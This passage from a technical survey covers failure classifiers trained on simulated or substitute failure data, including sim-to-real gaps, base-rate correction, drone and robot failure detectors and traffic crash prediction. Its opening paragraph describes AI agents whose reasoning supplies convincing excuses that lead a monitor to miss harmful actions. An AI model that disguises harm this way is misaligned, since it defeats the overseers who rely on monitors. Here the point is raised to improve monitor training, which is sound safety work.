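A guard that reads the agent's reasoning may also be misled by its excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. To prepare for this, a guard would need training examples in which a harmful action comes with a convincing excuse and the record contains evidence that refutes it. Records in which agents openly admit to doing harm would not prepare it for such cases.

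## How well substitute failure data transfer to real systems

A classifier trained on simulated, imagined or emulated failures may misjudge real ones. Real failures may look different, obey different physics, have other causes, be much rarer or come from a different agent. Engineers can correct for rarity with simple arithmetic, but they may not discover a cause missing from the training data until it leads to an accident.

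### Five differences

Simulated crash videos, for example, can look different from real traffic camera footage. *A Modular Zero-Shot Pipeline for Accident Detection, Localization, and Classification* (2026) describes a competition that supplied 2,211 simulated crash videos for development and tested detectors on 2,027 real surveillance recordings. The simulated videos all have a resolution of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The real ones are often blurred by compression or partly blocked by other objects, according to *SynCrash* (2026). A detector that looks for fine details of a collision may not find them in the real recordings.

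A real machine may not move as its simulator predicts. In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) used a simulator in which a drone moves exactly as commanded, but their real drone weighs 27 grams and drifts with the air. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing for such gaps by sending the same commands to the simulator and the machine and comparing the responses. It also warns that a simulator's labels can be wrong. For example, a simulator may count a part as properly inserted because it reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

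Simulated accidents can also have the wrong causes. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated a road junction in Leeds using a driving model trained on recordings. Their figures work out to 27 crashes in five simulated hours, while the police recorded eight in three years. The simulated cars evidently collided for reasons that seldom cause real crashes.

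*F4R* (2026) compares 24 robot policies in matched simulated and real tests. Policies that did well in one tended to do well in the other, with a correlation of 0.76. But one policy hung up a cup in 80% of real attempts and only 20% of simulated ones, so the base rate of failure in a detector's simulated training data would be four times the real rate.

Finally, the classifier may have to be applied to a different agent from the one it was trained on. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a failure detector on one robot policy, GR00T, and tested it on another, π0.5, in the same simulated kitchens. Its AUC over the first quarter of each attempt was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the type of task, compared with 0.76 on new tasks with GR00T.

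### Correcting for the base rate

Training sets for rare events usually contain a much larger share of them than real systems produce. Lipton and colleagues, for instance, trained their fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medical tests developed on a sample with too high a proportion of patients. It uses the term *prior probability shift* for a change in how common each class is while the cases within each class stay the same. In that case, Bayes' rule corrects the classifier's output without retraining.

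If s is the score, π the share of crashes in training and π′ their share in real use, then

real odds of a crash = s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Take a classifier trained on half crashes and half safe cases, so that the training odds are 1. A score of 0.999 gives odds of 999 to 1. If one real case in a million is a crash, the real odds are

999 × 1/999,999 ≈ 1/1,000,

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

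The score means the classifier has detected a sign that is 999 times as common among crashes as among safe cases. But there are 999,999 safe cases for every crash. If every crash showed this sign, so would about 1,001 of those safe cases, and only about one in 1,000 flagged cases would be a crash.

| Score after balanced training | If 1 case in 100 is a crash | If 1 in 10,000 is | If 1 in a million is |
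|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999999 | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

The correction doesn't change how cases rank by danger, so it can't improve a classifier's AUC. It only helps whoever sets the threshold interpret a score. A risk of 0.1% is still a concern because it is a thousand times the average risk, and an operator who allowed a thousand such actions should expect about one crash. Blocking all of them makes sense if a crash is more than a thousand times as bad as a needless stop.

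The formula gives the right answer under three conditions:

1. Crashes in training resemble real crashes, and safe cases in training resemble real safe cases.
2. On data like the training data, the scores are accurate probabilities.
3. Someone knows the real base rate.

The safe cases matter as much as the crashes. Suppose a pattern in the camera image appears in half of all crashes, both simulated and real, and in 0.05% of simulated safe cases. A model trained on equal numbers of simulated crashes and safe cases gives this pattern a score of 0.999. If wet roads produce the same pattern in 0.5% of real safe cases, it is a tenth as strong a sign of a crash, and the true risk is 0.01% instead of 0.1%.

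*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) limits its methods to classifiers whose outputs approximate probabilities. This condition is hard to verify for scores near 1. In the example, a score of 0.9999 would correspond to a risk of 1%, ten times the risk at 0.999. To tell these scores apart, engineers would need thousands of the highest-scoring test cases to determine whether one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is safe.

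If the base rate is wrong by some factor, the estimated probability is wrong by about the same factor. Li and colleagues put the probability of a crash in one time step of driving between one in a billion and one in a million. Over that range, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a crash probability between 0.0001% and 0.1%.

The other four differences can all violate the first condition. If the agent differs, for example, the same state may lead to a crash for a clumsy driver but not for a skilled one. *Shift Happens* (2021) treats such cases separately from prior probability shift, because both the risk attached to an input and the appearance of each class change. Adjusting the class frequencies then cannot correct the scores.

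### New worlds inside the simulator

Before moving a classifier to a real machine, researchers can test it in simulated worlds it hasn't seen. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using five-by-five grids that each contained a goal and one square of lava. The agent could enter the lava any number of times in training, and the program recorded which actions had led there. A classifier trained on these records then checked the agent's actions in new grids. If the classifier rejected the agent's first choice, it checked the next one, and if it rejected every action, the episode ended.

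A plain Q-network still entered lava in new grids after training on 1,000 others. Adding the classifier or averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made this less common. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the plain one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier rejected too many safe moves.

Their second test used a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. They didn't try the blocking classifier there. Averaging five agents, by majority vote or by combining their action probabilities, did not significantly reduce deaths. In CoinRun, the agent makes a bad jump several steps before it lands in the lava and can't save itself in the air, whereas in the grid the fatal action comes one step before the lava. A classifier that learns only from the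 last action before each death would also have difficulty with this delay.

The five agents were more useful for predicting deaths. Each one estimates the reward still to come, and Kenton and colleagues combined the mean of these estimates, μ, with their standard deviation, σ, into a warning score, αμ + βσ. Including σ helped to predict a death one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less with more training levels or when predicting ten steps ahead. A warning one step ahead is too late if the agent is already falling into the lava.

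Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, address worlds that differ more from those in training. They compare their agent to someone driving a rental car for the first time, who takes corners slowly until the car feels familiar. It works as follows:

1. In each training episode, the simulator changes something without telling the agent, such as the width of its car. Catastrophes are allowed.
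2. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the next state and whether it is catastrophic. Because the networks don't receive the width, their predictions cover a range of outcomes.
3. In a new world, the agent compares possible plans by R − λg, where R is a plan's predicted reward, g its predicted risk of catastrophe and λ the weight given to that risk.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and updates its model of how the world responds.

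The agents trained on simulated cars 0.05 to 0.10 wide, in the simulator's units, and had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. When the car was 0.20 wide, only the cautious agent completed the turn. It drove more slowly and took wider turns.

Caution helped much less in a pole-balancing task. The agent trained with pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8, and at lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every attempt. The cautious agent only kept the pole up longer. An agent that has seen wide variation can allow for uncertainty about a new environment, but it still needs to find an action that works there.

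Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that was cautious about low reward instead of labelled catastrophes. In a running task with a disabled joint, its reward was about 750, compared with 1,400 for the agent that had learned from catastrophe labels. This supports keeping catastrophe labels separate from reward. However, all the tests were in simulation, and the agents adapted over at least ten episodes in each new world, often causing catastrophes as they did so.

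### Mixing simulated and real experience

Kang and colleagues trained a real drone's vision in simulation and used real flight data to teach it how it moves. A network first learned to avoid collisions from 17 million examples in simulated copies of 16 buildings. The researchers then reused its vision layers, unchanged, in a new network that learned from one hour of real flight to predict the rewards of a sequence of steering commands over the next three seconds. The drone followed the sequence with the best predicted rewards.

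Each method had five attempts to fly down a hallway that was not in the real training data, with a limit of 86 seconds.

| Training | Median time to collision |
|---|---|
| Real flight only | 7.8 s |
| Simulation only | 16.5 s |
| Simulation, then the whole network retrained on real flight | 6.0 s |
| Vision layers from ordinary photographs, the rest from real flight | 9.5 s |
| Vision layers from simulated flight, the rest from real flight | 85.8 s |

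These differences are large for such a small experiment. Real flight alone gave the network too little variety, since all of it came from one hallway, and retraining the whole simulation-trained network on the same hour of flight made the results worse. Using simulation and real flight each for what it represented well worked much better than simply combining them. But the policy that collected the real data had trained only in simulation and collided after about 16 seconds in the later test, so the hour of real flight probably included many collisions, which a 27-gram drone can survive.

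The drone's remaining failures included flying into glass doors, as in the *CAD2RL* experiment with randomised images. The real training data contained no glass doors, and the drone could fly through many of those in the simulator, so the network learned in simulation to treat a real hazard as safe.

*SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses no simulator. A person drives a real robot around an office and sometimes tries to crash it, but an automatic brake stops the robot when a collision is imminent. The robot's policy receives a penalty each time the brake activates, so it learns to steer away earlier. The training data come from the same robot and surroundings in which the policy will be used, but the failures in the data are near misses, defined by when the brake activates. The policy can't learn from hazards that the brake fails to detect. Srouji and colleagues added ultrasonic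 sensors to detect glass, but their system still treats all obstacles as stationary.

### When the simulator reports no failure

The glass doors illustrate a wider problem with simulated safe labels. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) measures this problem with a small rover that drives laps using a camera and a neural network. A program searched for changes to the camera image that would make the rover leave its course. The researchers tested 60 of these changes, twice each in simulation and once each on the real rover, and compared each simulated result with the real one.

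| | Real rover left its course | Real rover completed the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left its course | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover completed the lap | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulator produced a failure, and in 47% of those where it produced a safe lap. The program had searched for harmful changes, so the 47% would presumably be lower in ordinary driving. The pattern is still bad for training a classifier because, although the simulated failures were mostly right, almost half of the simulated safe laps would have taught it to miss real failures.

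Improvements in video prediction don't necessarily transfer in full either. Training on simulated failed grasps reduced the squared pixel error of the best world model in *Beyond the Happy Path* by about 59% on simulated videos (a gain of 3.86 decibels), but by about 14% on real recordings of failures (0.68 decibels).

For road accidents, how well synthetic data transfers depends on the generator. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) describes real accident collections as too small to train deep networks, but criticises a collection of 691 simulated accidents as unrealistic, although it was based on official crash reports. *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* (2025) instead generates accident frames from real videos of safe driving. A crash predictor trained on these frames had an average precision of 0.758 on real accidents, compared with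 0.701 for one trained on real accident videos, but its AUC was lower, at 0.689 compared with 0.774. A predictor trained on frames from another generator had an AUC of 0.504, about the same as guessing.

### Failure detectors on real robots

ActProbe, Huang and colleagues' detector, uses only the movements that a robot's policy plans. One signal is how much each new plan differs from the previous one where the two overlap, much as in STAC. The other is the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small network takes in both signals over time, along with a description of the task. Because the detector doesn't use images, it can't become dependent on how a simulated kitchen looks.

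On new simulated tasks, the detector's early AUC averaged 0.74 across four combinations of policy and simulator. Huang and colleagues then tested the detector on a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton and put it in a dish. They had trained the detector and set its threshold entirely in simulation, on a different type of robot. They counted a detector as correct if it gave a warning during a failed attempt or gave no warning during a successful one.

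| Detector | Pear, correct of 12 | Milk carton, correct of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 | 5 |
| SAFE | 2 | 3 |
| STAC (simplified) | 0 | 1 |

Huang and colleagues present this as successful transfer, but ActProbe, the best detector, was right on 11 of 24 attempts, and tossing a coin would be right on 12 on average. STAC was right only once, which is far worse than chance and suggests a badly placed threshold. For instance, a detector that never gives a warning is always wrong if every attempt fails. The threshold was supposed to limit false alarms to 15% of successful attempts, but that guarantee holds only if real successes get scores similar to simulated ones. Counts of correct verdicts at one threshold can't show whether the signals still separated failures from successes, but the AUC on the real attempts would.

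*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes a monitor that researchers trained and tested separately in simulation and on a real robot, so it did not have to transfer from one to the other. It still did much worse on the robot. With the policy π0.5, its AUC was 0.991 in simulation. With a version of the same policy on the real robot, its AUC was 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task. The best of several monitor versions that the researchers had fixed in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70 on those tasks.

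The researchers blame the operator's early stopping, which meant that only 9% to 14% of the frames from a failed attempt showed the failure. The share was 64% to 66% in simulation, where failed attempts by another policy, OpenVLA, ran to the time limit. With as few simulated attempts as the robot had made, the median AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Training the robot's monitor on 14 attempts instead of 6 made no clear difference.

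These tests make a shortage of attempts an unlikely explanation, but they don't prove that early stopping caused the problem. Cutting the simulated recordings two seconds after each failure began would test this more directly. A simulated pot-lifting task offers some indirect support. The monitor received only the opening frames, most failures came later, and its AUC was 0.58. On the real cup task, the best monitor detected all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had been trained on.

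The researchers plan to record full-length failures, which is reasonable for cups and a pot lid. For more dangerous failures, a simulator could show what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in, provided its physics were accurate enough.

### Simulated conflicts and police records

Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated traffic can predict how often real crashes occur. They simulated the morning rush hour five times at each of five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using realistic traffic volumes. One set of simulations used a standard model with fixed driving rules, and the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They measured the time to collision in each conflict, then used extreme value theory to estimate from those times how often crashes would occur.

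The researchers compared the results with police crash records from 2021 to 2023. When they fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the five predictions, the learned model's prediction fell within the 95% interval around the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. At the junction with the most crashes, the model predicted 4.25 a year and the police recorded 2.67. At the junction with the fewest, it predicted 0.49 and they recorded 0.33.

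This is encouraging, especially since nobody had adjusted the model to these junctions. But the intervals are wide because the police recorded only 17 crashes across the five junctions in three years. A prediction of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The results also depended on how the researchers combined the simulated hours. When they put all five hours into a single fit, the average error fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 crashes a year, but only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals.

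The rule-based model gave no useful predictions. Four of its fits were invalid, and the fifth predicted no crashes. Earlier studies had more success with the same model after adjusting it to traffic recorded at each junction, which is impossible before a junction is built.

Counting the learned model's simulated crashes worked far worse than extrapolating from its conflicts (near misses), with predictions ranging from 0 to 47,304 crashes a year. Some of this was unavoidable because only five hours were simulated. A single crash in that time scales up to 1,752 a year, while even a perfect simulator would almost always produce none. The predictions of zero at some junctions are therefore not evidence against the model, but the 27 crashes at one junction are. Liu and colleagues attribute the unrealistic crashes to the training data, which contain many conflicts and hardly any crashes. If they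 are right, this simulator's conflicts would make better training examples for a classifier than its crashes.

Such a comparison is possible only where accidents have already happened. Three years without a crash at a junction would rule out rates above roughly one a year, but wouldn't show whether the rate is one crash in 5 years or one in 500. A new kind of catastrophe has never happened anywhere, so a prediction of one in a million fits the record as well as one in a billion.

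Engineers can still check the stages before an accident. Liu and colleagues compared simulated times to collision with measurements from real junctions and found that the learned model matched the measurements much better than the rule-based one. They also found that the learned model's vehicles almost never exceeded 10 metres per second, so its data would be of little use for training a classifier on high-speed crashes. But a good match on ordinary traffic and conflicts does not show that a model simulates the step from conflict to crash accurately. The learned model passed that check and still produced 27 crashes in five hours at a junction where the police had recorded eight in three years.
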